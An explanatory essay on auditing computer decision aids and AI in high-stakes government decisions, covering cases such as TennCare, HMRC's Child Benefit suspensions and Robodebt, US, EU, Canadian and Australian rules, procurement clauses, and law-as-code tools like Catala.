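# Auditable decision aids and AI in high-stakes government decisions

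## What it means to be able to check a government decision

Government agencies use computer tools to help decide who receives a benefit, which tax returns to inspect and how long a sentence to impose. A decision aid is a computer tool whose output an official uses in deciding a case or the agency adopts directly as its decision. A decision is high-stakes when it has a legal or other serious effect on someone's rights, income, liberty, health or safety. In an audit, someone who neither made nor uses the tool checks whether it does what its makers claim and what the law requires.

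In a hypothetical case, a woman with a seventeen-year-old son applies for a heating allowance. The agency refuses her because its program calculates her household income as £1,540 a month, above the £1,500 limit. An auditor would ask separately whether the rule was lawful, whether the agency applied that rule, and whether the result was correct for her facts.

Any one of these can be wrong while the other two are right. Suppose the statute lets the agency count only the income of adults, but the agency's own regulation counts everyone over sixteen. The program follows the regulation and adds in £150 that the son earns on Saturdays. The wage figures are accurate, but the refusal is still unlawful because the woman herself earns £1,390. Or suppose the regulation is sound and grants a £100 deduction for medical costs, but the programmers forgot to include it. A lawyer could not find that mistake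 by reading the regulation. Or the regulation and the program may both be correct, but the payroll data credit her with a shift that another worker of the same name did. Someone would have to check her payslips to find that error.

A correct result also proves little about the regulation behind it. A household on £4,000 a month is over the limit with or without the son's wages, so an auditor could find a hundred such refusals correct and still not know whether the regulation is lawful.

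Tennessee has had both an unlawful rule and a lawful rule that a computer program failed to apply. TennCare, the state's version of Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities), covers about 1.7 million people, each of whom must fit at least one of dozens of eligibility categories. In March 2019 it introduced a computerised system to determine who qualified. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found after a trial that programming errors and design defects had kept TennCare from consistently considering all the categories, which were themselves lawful. The court also held unlawful a policy that denied people a hearing unless their appeal raised a "valid factual dispute". Applying that policy without error would not have made it lawful. TennCare's letters had told people that it had considered every basis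 of eligibility, every programme rule and all the facts, and the court found those letters misleading. Auditors therefore have good reason to test an agency's claim that it applied the rule.

The remaining failure is a wrong result on the facts, as happened with Child Benefit in the United Kingdom. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families, broadly on condition that they live in the country. The Home Office, the interior ministry, matched airline data against HMRC's claimant records and passed on people who seemed to have been abroad for more than twelve weeks. Between August and October 2025 HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries from these matches and suspended payment as it opened each one. The National Audit Office, in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), estimated that 38% of the matches HMRC investigated proved ineligible,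 while 59% either proved eligible or dropped out after a check of payroll records. More than 8,000 genuine claimants lost payments without warning, according to the National Audit Office's press notice *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*. The errors arose because the travel data could make people look as if they had left for good when they had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through Ireland, over the land border, or had cancelled a trip.

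HMRC had known about such limits. In its 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll records for signs that a claimant was still working in the country, which removed 12% of matches before anyone lost a payment. For the full rollout, HMRC had only temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. HMRC was not required to tell the board that had approved the rollout based on the pilot. So even an auditor who had carefully examined the pilot would not have examined the procedure used on families a year later. The National Audit Office did not review individual claims. Its audit could establish that the procedure wrongly suspended many people's payments, but each family would still have to prove its own case.

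Between pilot and rollout, HMRC's process lacked procedural regularity, which *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) describes as deciding every case under the same rule, fixed in advance. The paper adds that a consistently applied rule may still be bad policy.

### Four kinds of decision aid

How much an auditor can determine depends heavily on the tool. A rule program, such as Tennessee's eligibility system, consists of instructions that people wrote, usually from a statute or regulation (for example, "if income exceeds £1,500, refuse"). An auditor can compare each line with the part of the law it implements, test the program on invented households, and trace any refusal to the condition that triggered it. This work is tedious when dozens of categories interact, but it is straightforward.

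A solver is a program that searches for a solution, or the best solution, that satisfies a stated set of constraints. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* gives an example. A university has 400 students but only 100 dormitory places, and the dean has listed pairs of incompatible students. The housing office must choose 100 students with no listed pair among them. The search may hit millions of dead ends, but an auditor can ignore them and check the final list of students against the dean's list.

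Statistical scores and language models are both learned models, which are programs whose behaviour developers fit to data instead of writing out as rules. To build one that predicts overpaid benefits, a developer might start with a formula that has adjustable numbers, called weights, such as one for recent changes of address and another for gaps in employment. The developer runs the formula on thousands of old cases with known outcomes, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the predictions as close to those outcomes as it can. The developer then freezes the weights, and the agency applies the formula to new people.

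A learned model might give a change of address a weight of 0.7 because that number fitted the old cases, even though nobody chose it and no statute contains it. If investigators in those cases mostly looked at one neighbourhood, the weights may well reproduce that focus. When a decision follows a written rule, somebody wrote that rule and can be asked to defend it, whereas a learned model's decision traces back to data and a fitting procedure. This is why, as Kroll and colleagues point out, the source code alone shows how the model learned but not the rule it learned.

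A statistical score reduces a person's record to a number. COMPAS, a commercial product for criminal courts, rates defendants from one to ten on how likely they are to reoffend. In one well-known American case, the judge cited the defendant's scores in justifying a six-year prison sentence, and neither he nor his lawyer could see how the company's formula had produced them. An auditor who has the weights and inputs can recompute a score exactly, and one who has enough past cases can measure how often high scorers reoffended. Neither check shows that the score was right about one defendant, because even if six in ten people with his record reoffend, he may be among the four who don't.

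A language model is a learned model, usually with billions of weights, that developers fit to enormous quantities of text so that it can generate text a fragment at a time. An official might use one to condense a 300-page medical file before ruling on a disability claim. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) lists "Summarization of Clinical Data" among the uses that the US Department of Veterans Affairs classes as high-impact, the federal label for AI uses with serious consequences. An auditor can catch a false statement in such a summary fairly easily by checking the relevant page, but finding an omission is much harder because it requires reading the whole file, which is the work the agency wanted to save. The software also commonly picks its fragments partly at random, so a second run on the same file may produce a different summary. According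 to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), administrators can trace an odd result from a database query step by step, but when an AI system suggests denying someone a benefit, the reasoning may be hard to explain or reproduce.

### Five things that "transparent" can mean

Agencies that defend a tool and critics who attack it both like the word "transparent", and they often mean different things by it.

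Publishing the code lets outsiders read it, but they may not find its flaws. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* cites Heartbleed, a flaw that entered the security software OpenSSL in 2011 and that nobody identified until 2014. The code was public, top computer scientists worked with it regularly, and hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on it. Publication also does not show that the agency ran the published code on a particular person's case. Sometimes publication is a bad idea, and Kroll and colleagues give the example of selecting tax returns for audit, where full disclosure would help tax cheats.

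Explaining an output means saying what led to it, such as an income £40 over the limit. The explanation can be entirely accurate even if the decision is wrong. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that problems often originate outside the model, in the purpose people use it for or the assumptions and organisation around it, so a review has to cover the whole process from commissioning to consequences. In the British case, for example, a family could not have learned from any explanation of how the travel match worked that HMRC had moved the payroll check because it was short of experienced staff. A language model's explanation of its own answer is also just more generated text, and may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

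Reproducing an output means running the same tool on the same input and getting the same output. This is straightforward for a rule program if the agency kept the right version and the data. Kroll, in a piece for LSE, uses a computerised lottery to show how reproduction can fail even when reviewers can see all the code. The software draws its randomness from the state of the machine at that moment, including disk activity and mouse movements. A later reviewer cannot recreate that state to confirm that the right person won. Even when reproduction succeeds, it repeats any mistakes in the program, so a program that skips an eligibility category will skip it on every run.

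Another way to check an answer is with a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simpler program confirm the answer. Näher, Schweitzer and their co-authors describe certificates as a way to be sure of a result without trusting the algorithm that found it. Nobody has to repeat the search, but the assurance covers only the problem as stated.

A decision is right if the law, properly read, gives that result on the true facts. The agency in the invented case could publish its program, explain the refusal, reproduce it on demand and prove its arithmetic correct. It would still owe the woman her heating allowance if someone else had worked the extra shift.

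### Why an answer can be easier to check than to find

A sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits already printed in it. The player fills in the rest so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from one to nine. Solving it can take an hour and involve several mistakes. Checking a completed grid takes 27 short inspections, one for each row, column and box, and a glance to confirm that the printed digits are still in place. The check is the same whether the player used logic, guessed or copied the answer.

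The dormitory list has the same gap between checking an answer and finding one, but the gap is far larger. A hundred chosen students make 4,950 pairs, and an ordinary laptop can look them all up in the dean's list in a fraction of a second. But the number of ways to choose 100 students from 400 has 97 digits, which is too many to try one by one. Good solvers rule out huge batches of possibilities at once, though they aren't guaranteed to finish quickly. No one yet knows whether every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a quick method of finding them, which is known as the P versus NP question.

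This asymmetry is very useful to an auditor, within limits. The check takes the constraints as given, so if the dean left a feuding pair off the list of incompatible students, an allocation that includes both will pass. The check also confirms only that the chosen allocation is acceptable. If the housing office tells a rejected student that no acceptable allocation could have included her, the chosen one does not prove it, because that is a claim about every other possible allocation. To prove it, the office would need a certificate, which may be far longer than the allocation itself. Many government questions, such as whether a bad back prevents someone from working, have no check of this sort.

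### How much AI the US government reports

US federal agencies have to list their uses of AI every year, and the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, combines the lists. The combined list for 2025 has 3,611 entries. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports a rise of nearly 70% from 2024, which fits the count of 2,133 for that year in FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. Government Executive reports a rise of 105% because it uses a lower 2024 count of 1,757.

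Some of the growth comes from changes in how uses are counted. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to a change in reporting, chiefly the inclusion of research projects. Without NASA, the total would still have risen by about 1,000. Not all 3,600 entries are tools in use on people's cases. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses with a reported stage of development were in pilot or pre-deployment, and about 9% of all entries are tools that agencies have retired. Agencies classed 445 uses, or 12%, as high-impact.

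The inventory of government AI uses has large omissions. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most basic and applied research. Agencies may also withhold from the public version anything that the law protects from disclosure. They need only mention twenty common commercial uses collectively, including writing first drafts and summarising long reports. If an official reads an AI summary before deciding a case, the tool may therefore appear in the inventory only as a line on a standard list, unless the agency has classed that use as high-impact. Brookings adds that the inventory does not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body.

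A federal list of AI also omits state systems such as Tennessee's, and a traditional rule-based program may not count as AI. The form has no field for how many decisions a tool affects, so one entry could represent a dozen cases or several million. The form does have questions about testing, independent review and appeals for high-impact uses. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information on safeguards.

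An agency that wants its decisions to hold up when an outsider checks them has to start long before the first case. It works out what the law, the risk class and the supplier's contract require, then turns the statute into a program and tests it. If it relies on a solver, it needs a way to check the solver's answers, and some regulators have experience accepting such answers. It also has to keep a record that proves it followed the announced rule. If it uses a learned model, it has to re-run the model even though the output may change, prove which model produced an output, and test whether the model decides accurately and fairly. It then has to measure what human review adds, and after that handle notice, appeal and the correction of past decisions. The sections below follow this order, and most of them address the difficult question of what an outsider can still check when nobody can reproduce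 a model's output.

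## Setting the requirements in law, risk class and contract

A tool's risk class determines which tests an agency must run and which documents it must keep. The duty to give reasons determines what the agency must be able to tell the person affected, and the contract determines whether the supplier has to hand over the material the agency needs to meet these requirements.

Suppose a benefits agency wants to buy a language model to summarise the medical files in disability claims, with an official still signing every decision. Whether the agency must test the summaries first depends on the country and, in the United States, also on how the agency describes the way its officials use them.

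### The US test for high-impact AI

US federal agencies work under OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office usually called M-25-21. It defines AI as high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The word "a" allows a decision to have more than one principal basis, so an AI summary that officials weigh alongside a doctor's letter could still count.

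OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when agencies use it for certain purposes, including deciding who gets or keeps a benefit, detecting benefit fraud, predicting reoffending, diagnosing patients, vetting visa applicants, and hiring or dismissing federal staff. An official can rebut the presumption by sending written reasons to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary of them.

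Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact uses. The agency must test the tool before deployment, complete an impact assessment and monitor the tool in use. It must also train the tool's operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", and users and the public must be able to give feedback. A reviewer who had no part in developing the tool must comment on the impact assessment, though this reviewer works for the same agency.

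If the agency has no access to the code or the model, it may test by sending queries and observing the outputs, or by giving test data to the vendor and getting results back. The second method is weak because the agency must rely on the vendor to say which model produced the results.

M-25-21 has large gaps. It excludes software that runs only on rules people wrote, so a federal copy of Tennessee's eligibility system would not have to follow any of the seven practices. It exempts small, short pilots. A chief AI officer may waive a practice that would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. OMB states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant whose agency skipped the tests would have to rely on another law.

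### The April 2026 deadline and the uses that changed class

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices, and had to stop using any high-impact tool that did not meet them. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as not completed. The State Department gave no information about appeals for either of its two remaining uses. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services neither answered nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security's high-impact tools include Mobile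 Fortify, an app officers use to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching.

Some agencies have ended these duties for a tool by reclassifying it as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records system, and the Department of Energy did it with two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory. Both may well be right, since an office assistant rarely decides anyone's case. But the rules encourage agencies to reclassify a tool rather than seek a waiver. Reclassifying lifts all seven required practices and takes a written explanation, while a waiver lifts only the practices it names, and the chief AI officer has to report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. FedScoop found hardly any waivers in use.

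Agencies also apply the test very differently. High-impact uses made up 59% of the 2025 inventory at Veterans Affairs, 36% at Justice and 23% at Homeland Security. Health and Human Services listed two among nearly 450 entries, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, and neither tool was in operation yet. Departments do different work, so the gap alone doesn't prove misclassification. Individual entries at Health and Human Services are more worrying. One planned tool would read essays from applicants for nursing scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring", yet the department did not list it as even presumed high-impact. Two other entries concern forms that report worries about the safety of children released from government care. The 2024 entry described AI that would recommend which forms to handle first, and the department placed it in the stricter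 class then in use. A very similar 2025 entry mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete, and the department concluded that the output was not a principal basis for any decision.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) turned this reasoning into general advice. As FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports, OPM told agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact, although federal hiring is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. OPM argues that when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, the official's own review justifies the decision. OPM added that human oversight alone is not enough for the exemption, which follows from M-25-21, because the memo allows a high-impact finding with or without oversight.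 Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without formally deciding it.

OPM's argument works if officials do carry out that review, and somebody would have to check whether they do. Imagine that 900 people apply for a post, a model scores them all, and an official carefully reads the files of the top 30. OPM's description may fit those 30, but nobody looked at anything except the score for the other 870. Once the agency has classed the tool as not high-impact, M-25-21 no longer obliges it to test or monitor the tool, so it may never collect the evidence that the classification was wrong. The agency could guard against this by recording, when it classifies the tool, what officials will see besides the output and how many files they will read in full. An auditor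 could then compare that record with what the office does a year later.

### Thresholds in Europe, Canada and Australia

The European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses in an annex. They include AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, and many uses in policing, migration and the courts. The supplier of such a system has to manage its risks, document it, test its accuracy and build in automatic logging. The public body that uses it must assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months, register the use and assess its effect on fundamental rights before starting.

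Under the Act, a supplier can classify a system as not high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The supplier of the medical-file summariser would probably claim this exemption. It does not cover systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate things like a person's health, finances or behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether summarising a medical file counts as profiling.

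None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as a tool that assesses benefit claims, from 2 December 2027, according to both the Slovenian regulator AKOS and the leasing industry's association Leaseurope. They will apply to AI embedded in products from 2 August 2028.

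Canada's Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has bound federal departments since 2019, has a much lower threshold. It covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in an administrative decision, including programs that follow written rules, so both the medical-file summariser and a Tennessee-style eligibility program would fall under it. Before launch, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment of roughly a hundred questions about the decision, the data and the people affected, and publishes the result. The score puts the system on one of four levels, ranging from brief, reversible effects to permanent ones. Expert review starts at the second level, and a human must make the final decision at the top two.

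Canadian departments score themselves, so they can also understate their risks. They gain less by doing so than American agencies do, because even at the lowest level they must test the system and tell people about it. Outsiders can also read the published answers and dispute them.

Australia has no general rules of this kind. In July 2026, according to iTnews, the federal government put the Attorney-General in charge of work on a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. A royal commission had recommended better regulation after Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that automatically raised debts against welfare recipients.

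While this framework was still a plan, a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, proposed to let computer systems make "evaluative determinations". The bill's explanatory memorandum defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. A program can easily look up whether an applicant is under 65, but deciding whether a modified van is a reasonable and necessary support for a particular person requires judgement. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill would let the minister automate decisions that ordinarily depend on human evaluation, and would make them harder to review.

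An auditor can check a computed income against a statutory limit, but the statute gives no similar standard for checking a discretionary decision, and if a computer made the decision, there is no official to ask for reasons. A defender of the bill could fairly reply that officials are inconsistent and that a program would at least treat like cases alike. However, an outsider could confirm that consistency only if the agency wrote down how the program gets from the facts to the judgement.

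Australia's aged-care system suggests what can go wrong. Since November 2025, an assessment tool has set older people's funding levels using data collected by human assessors, who could not override it. iTnews reported that many people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened were given less support. The health department received 834 requests for internal review. That figure is not an error rate, but it helped persuade the Senate to pass a bill requiring such tools to support professional judgement, not replace it. As of July, the lower house had not voted on the bill.

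### What courts have required agencies to explain

An agency's obligations to a person who loses a job or a benefit depend on more than classifying the tool correctly. Judges in several countries have refused to accept tools that nobody could check.

The school district in Houston, Texas, used scores from the software company SAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The scores estimated how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results. SAS withheld its equations and code from both the teachers and the district as trade secrets. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that this denied them due process, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores for mistakes. The district had also told teachers that it could not correct one score without re-running the analysis for everybody,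 which would cost money and might change other teachers' results. The court reasoned that if a secret formula is incompatible with due process, the agency has to stop using it for such decisions. It did not order SAS to disclose its trade secrets. This was a pre-trial ruling and the parties settled, so it does not bind other courts. The teachers lost their separate argument that using the scores was irrational.

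In decision 2018-765 DC, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that lets public bodies make some individual decisions by algorithm alone, subject to conditions. The agency must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. The Council therefore held that an algorithm cannot be the sole basis of a decision if it can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. A learned model with frozen weights meets this requirement if the agency approves each new version. A model that a vendor updates on its own servers without the agency's approval is much harder to defend.

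The Dutch SyRI system linked data from many public bodies to flag people for investigation of possible benefit or tax fraud. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour if they knew them. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life because it was not transparent or verifiable enough. The court could not test the government's account of how the system worked, and the law did not provide for a full independent review of a project beforehand. An agency with a good reason to keep a model secret from the public therefore still needs an independent reviewer who can examine it.

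In case C-203/22 (2025), an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU Court of Justice held that under EU data-protection law she could demand an intelligible explanation of how the check had actually used her data to reach its result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests case by case. The case concerned a private firm, but the same law binds most public bodies. The duty to explain applies to automated decisions, and in 2023 the court had held that producing a credit score counts as one if the lender draws strongly on it. A public agency in the EU therefore cannot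 always avoid the duty by having an official sign off on a score.

These rulings concern tools that are secret and tools that can't be explained, and an agency can solve only the first problem by contract. A supplier can promise to show a court its model, but a judge still couldn't work out the reason for a particular refusal from billions of weights. For a language model, the most practical explanation may be the kind the EU court described, where someone changes a fact in the file and checks whether the answer changes. That requires access to the same model, possibly long after the decision.

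### What to secure in the contract

In September 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, issued a standard clause for language-model contracts. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause took effect on 19 October as a deviation from GSA's regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow.

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was meant for contracts for AI capabilities in general. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the final clause applies only where a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of the model. The clause therefore doesn't cover a purely statistical fraud score, and it generally doesn't cover a contractor's internal use of a language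 model. If an agency paid a company to assess disability claims and the company's staff summarised the files with their own chatbot, the clause would probably not apply unless the contracting officer insisted.

Many commenters were relieved by the final text. Earlier drafts had required vendors to follow "unbiased AI principles". *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, who called that requirement technically and contractually unworkable. The final text instead requires vendors to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity, but it still allows the government to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said she did not know exactly what that meant. Without a definition, a vendor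 cannot show that its model passes the test, and officials could use the test to punish a vendor for its politics.

PSC (2026), the trade association for government contractors, complained that the June draft put unworkable obligations on developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The final clause exempts fully open models from the rules on foreign control, but not models released with only their weights, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The treatment of open-weight models affects auditing because an agency can store such a model and run it again years later.

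An auditor will need four things in writing: notice of changes, access to old versions, logs, and permission to test. The GSA clause is strongest on notice. Contractors must give 30 days' written warning before a material change such as replacing the model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). They must also report within seven days any change that makes the model less truthful or weakens its safeguards. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so officials may have used a degraded model for weeks before hearing about it.

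Old versions get much less protection. Before a contractor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Where another company controls the model, the contractor only has to pass on the retirement notice within five business days and do its best to provide the successor. These periods help an agency test the replacement but don't preserve the original. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. If an official refused a claim in November with that model's help, there might be nobody outside Anthropic who could run it by the time of a February hearing. An agency that expects appeals should get a written promise that the old version will stay available until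 the time for appealing has passed, or use a model whose weights it holds itself.

The clause requires a summary of the intermediate steps the system records, such as the documents it retrieved, and an administrative audit trail that the agency can download. It expressly does not treat the summary, which covers only recorded steps, as an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. The government owns its data under the clause, but according to Mondaq, the definition of the model's outputs leaves out metadata and logs. An agency should therefore list the log entries it needs, specify how long the contractor must keep them, and ask for its own copy.

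The clause gives the government stronger testing rights than M-25-21's fallback of sending data to the vendor. The government may run its own automated tests on the system as its staff actually use it, and may suspend the model at any time. But much of the other evidence will be suppliers' own statements, because contractors can show compliance partly through subcontractors' attestations, as the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The right to test also belongs to the government, so a claimant's expert could not simply invoke it. Canada's directive goes further by requiring departments that license proprietary software to keep the right to access and test every released version and the right to authorise outsiders to audit it. The section on testing learned models covers how much an auditor can learn from each level of access.

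When the contract ends, contractors must permanently delete government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned weights (those adjusted on the agency's own material) and all backups, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects the privacy of the people in the files, but it could also destroy the only copy of a model that helped decide thousands of claims, some still under appeal. Legal 500 advises contractors to resolve conflicts with record-retention rules in advance. The contracting officer can do this by requiring, in the original contract, that the contractor give the agency a copy of the weights before deleting its own.

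## Turning a statute into a program and testing it

A program that applies written rules can give the same unlawful answer on every run. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, applied an unlawful rule to hundreds of thousands of people.

### Robodebt

Australian income support depends on what a person earned in each fortnight. From 2015 to 2019 the Department of Human Services searched for people who had under-reported their earnings, going back to the 2010–11 tax year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the procedure. The department took a person's annual employment income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in the year, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that the reported figure was right. If they couldn't,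 it demanded that they repay the benefits they would not have been entitled to at the higher income.

In a simplified example with invented figures, a woman earns $1,400 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and she claims a benefit only when she has no work. The benefit is $500 a fortnight, cut by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $150. She truthfully reports no income and receives the full $500 each time. The program takes the $18,200 on her tax record for the year and averages it to $700 a fortnight. That is $550 above the threshold, which would cut the benefit by $275. The program therefore bills her $275 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, a total of $3,575, although she owes nothing because she had no income in those fortnights.

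An auditor who ran her figures through the same program would also get $3,575. The formula is correct for someone who earns $700 every fortnight, so testing it only on steady earners would not have revealed the fault. But many people on benefits don't have steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later Royal Commission, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. According to LSJ, a law journal, the department had previously used averaging fairly rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement.

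The Social Security Act 1991 did not permit the department to establish a debt this way. The Department of Social Services, responsible for welfare policy, had advised before the scheme began that the proposed averaging was unlawful. The proposal put to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle, and the committee approved it. In 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded that the scheme was consistent with the legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It judged that both officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The Ombudsman's mistake shows the risk to auditors of relying on an agency for legal advice about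 its own program.

The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process did not comply with the law. By then, according to Mortgage Business, the scheme had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly collected more than $750 million from 381,000 people and later had to repay it.

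The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, found that the scheme did not calculate income as the Act required, was often inaccurate, and caused people distress and suffering. Its *Report* (2023) recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law.

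Publishing the averaging rule would have helped, because it fits in one sentence and a welfare lawyer could have compared it with the Act in an afternoon. But publication alone would not have been enough. Critics were publicly attacking the averaging by the end of 2016, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected it while the scheme continued.

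### Code that a lawyer can read

Robodebt's program did what its designers intended, but Tennessee's failed to apply eligibility categories that were lawful. To catch an error like Tennessee's, a lawyer has to compare the code with the statute, which is difficult with most government software.

The French tax authority, the DGFiP, computes each taxpayer's bill from about 3,500 pages of tax code. It writes its rules in M, a programming language that dates from 1990, and has published them. An outsider could not recompute a tax bill from the published rules alone, because the authority had worked around M's shortcomings with hand-written code in another language, C. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020) describes how researchers worked out exactly what M instructions do and built Mlang, an open-source compiler (a program that translates code from one language to another). Mlang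 replaces the C code and can translate the tax rules into Python, which many more people can read. The authority had begun moving its system to Mlang when the paper appeared.

The researchers tested Mlang on the authority's private test cases, which lawyers had written. Bae (2026) reports in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* that Mlang passed all 476 usable cases for 2018. This is good evidence that Mlang computes what the authority intends, but it doesn't show whether the authority reads the tax code correctly. Outsiders also can't repeat the test without the private cases.

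Mlang makes existing code easier to run and analyse. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko designed another language, Catala, so that new code would resemble the statute. Statutes usually state a general rule and then list exceptions, often many paragraphs later, and *Catala* (2021) explains how the language builds in this pattern. Take an invented clause from the heating allowance:

1. A household qualifies if its monthly income is no more than £1,500.
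2. If a member of the household is aged 75 or over, the limit is £1,800.

In slightly simplified Catala, the limit becomes:

```
definition income_limit equals £1,500

exception definition income_limit
  under condition oldest_member_age >= 75
  consequence equals £1,800
```

The first line implements the limit in paragraph 1 and the rest implements paragraph 2. A lawyer can read each piece of code next to its paragraph, and if Parliament repeals paragraph 2, the programmer deletes the matching exception. In an ordinary programming language, a programmer might well merge both paragraphs into one long condition. After twenty amendments, it would be hard to tell which part of the condition came from which provision.

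Suppose paragraph 3 sets a limit of £1,200 for households in subsidised housing. A 78-year-old in a subsidised flat falls under both exceptions, and the clause doesn't specify which one prevails. A Catala program stops and reports the conflict unless someone has ranked the exceptions. In an ordinary program, whichever condition the programmer wrote first might decide the case, and nobody would notice that a programmer had settled a legal question.

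Bae reports that when researchers encoded French family benefits in Catala, their results matched the official simulator and exposed a rule missing from OpenFisca, an open-source program for tax and benefit law. In another study Bae describes, legally trained people encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act, and their versions diverged unless they had first agreed on the meaning of key terms. Readable code helps a second lawyer find and dispute the first one's interpretation, but the two may still disagree.

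Encoded law can also help outsiders check decisions that an agency made without using it. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system for California's food benefit that compares the agency's stated reason for a decision and the facts of the case with encoded eligibility rules. The agency's notice is often the only public evidence of how it applied the rules.

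### Tests that need no known answer

The obvious way to test software that calculates benefits or taxes is to enter a household's details and compare the result with the correct one. But someone has to work out the correct result, which for a complicated tax return is slow, expensive and open to argument. Software engineers call this the oracle problem.

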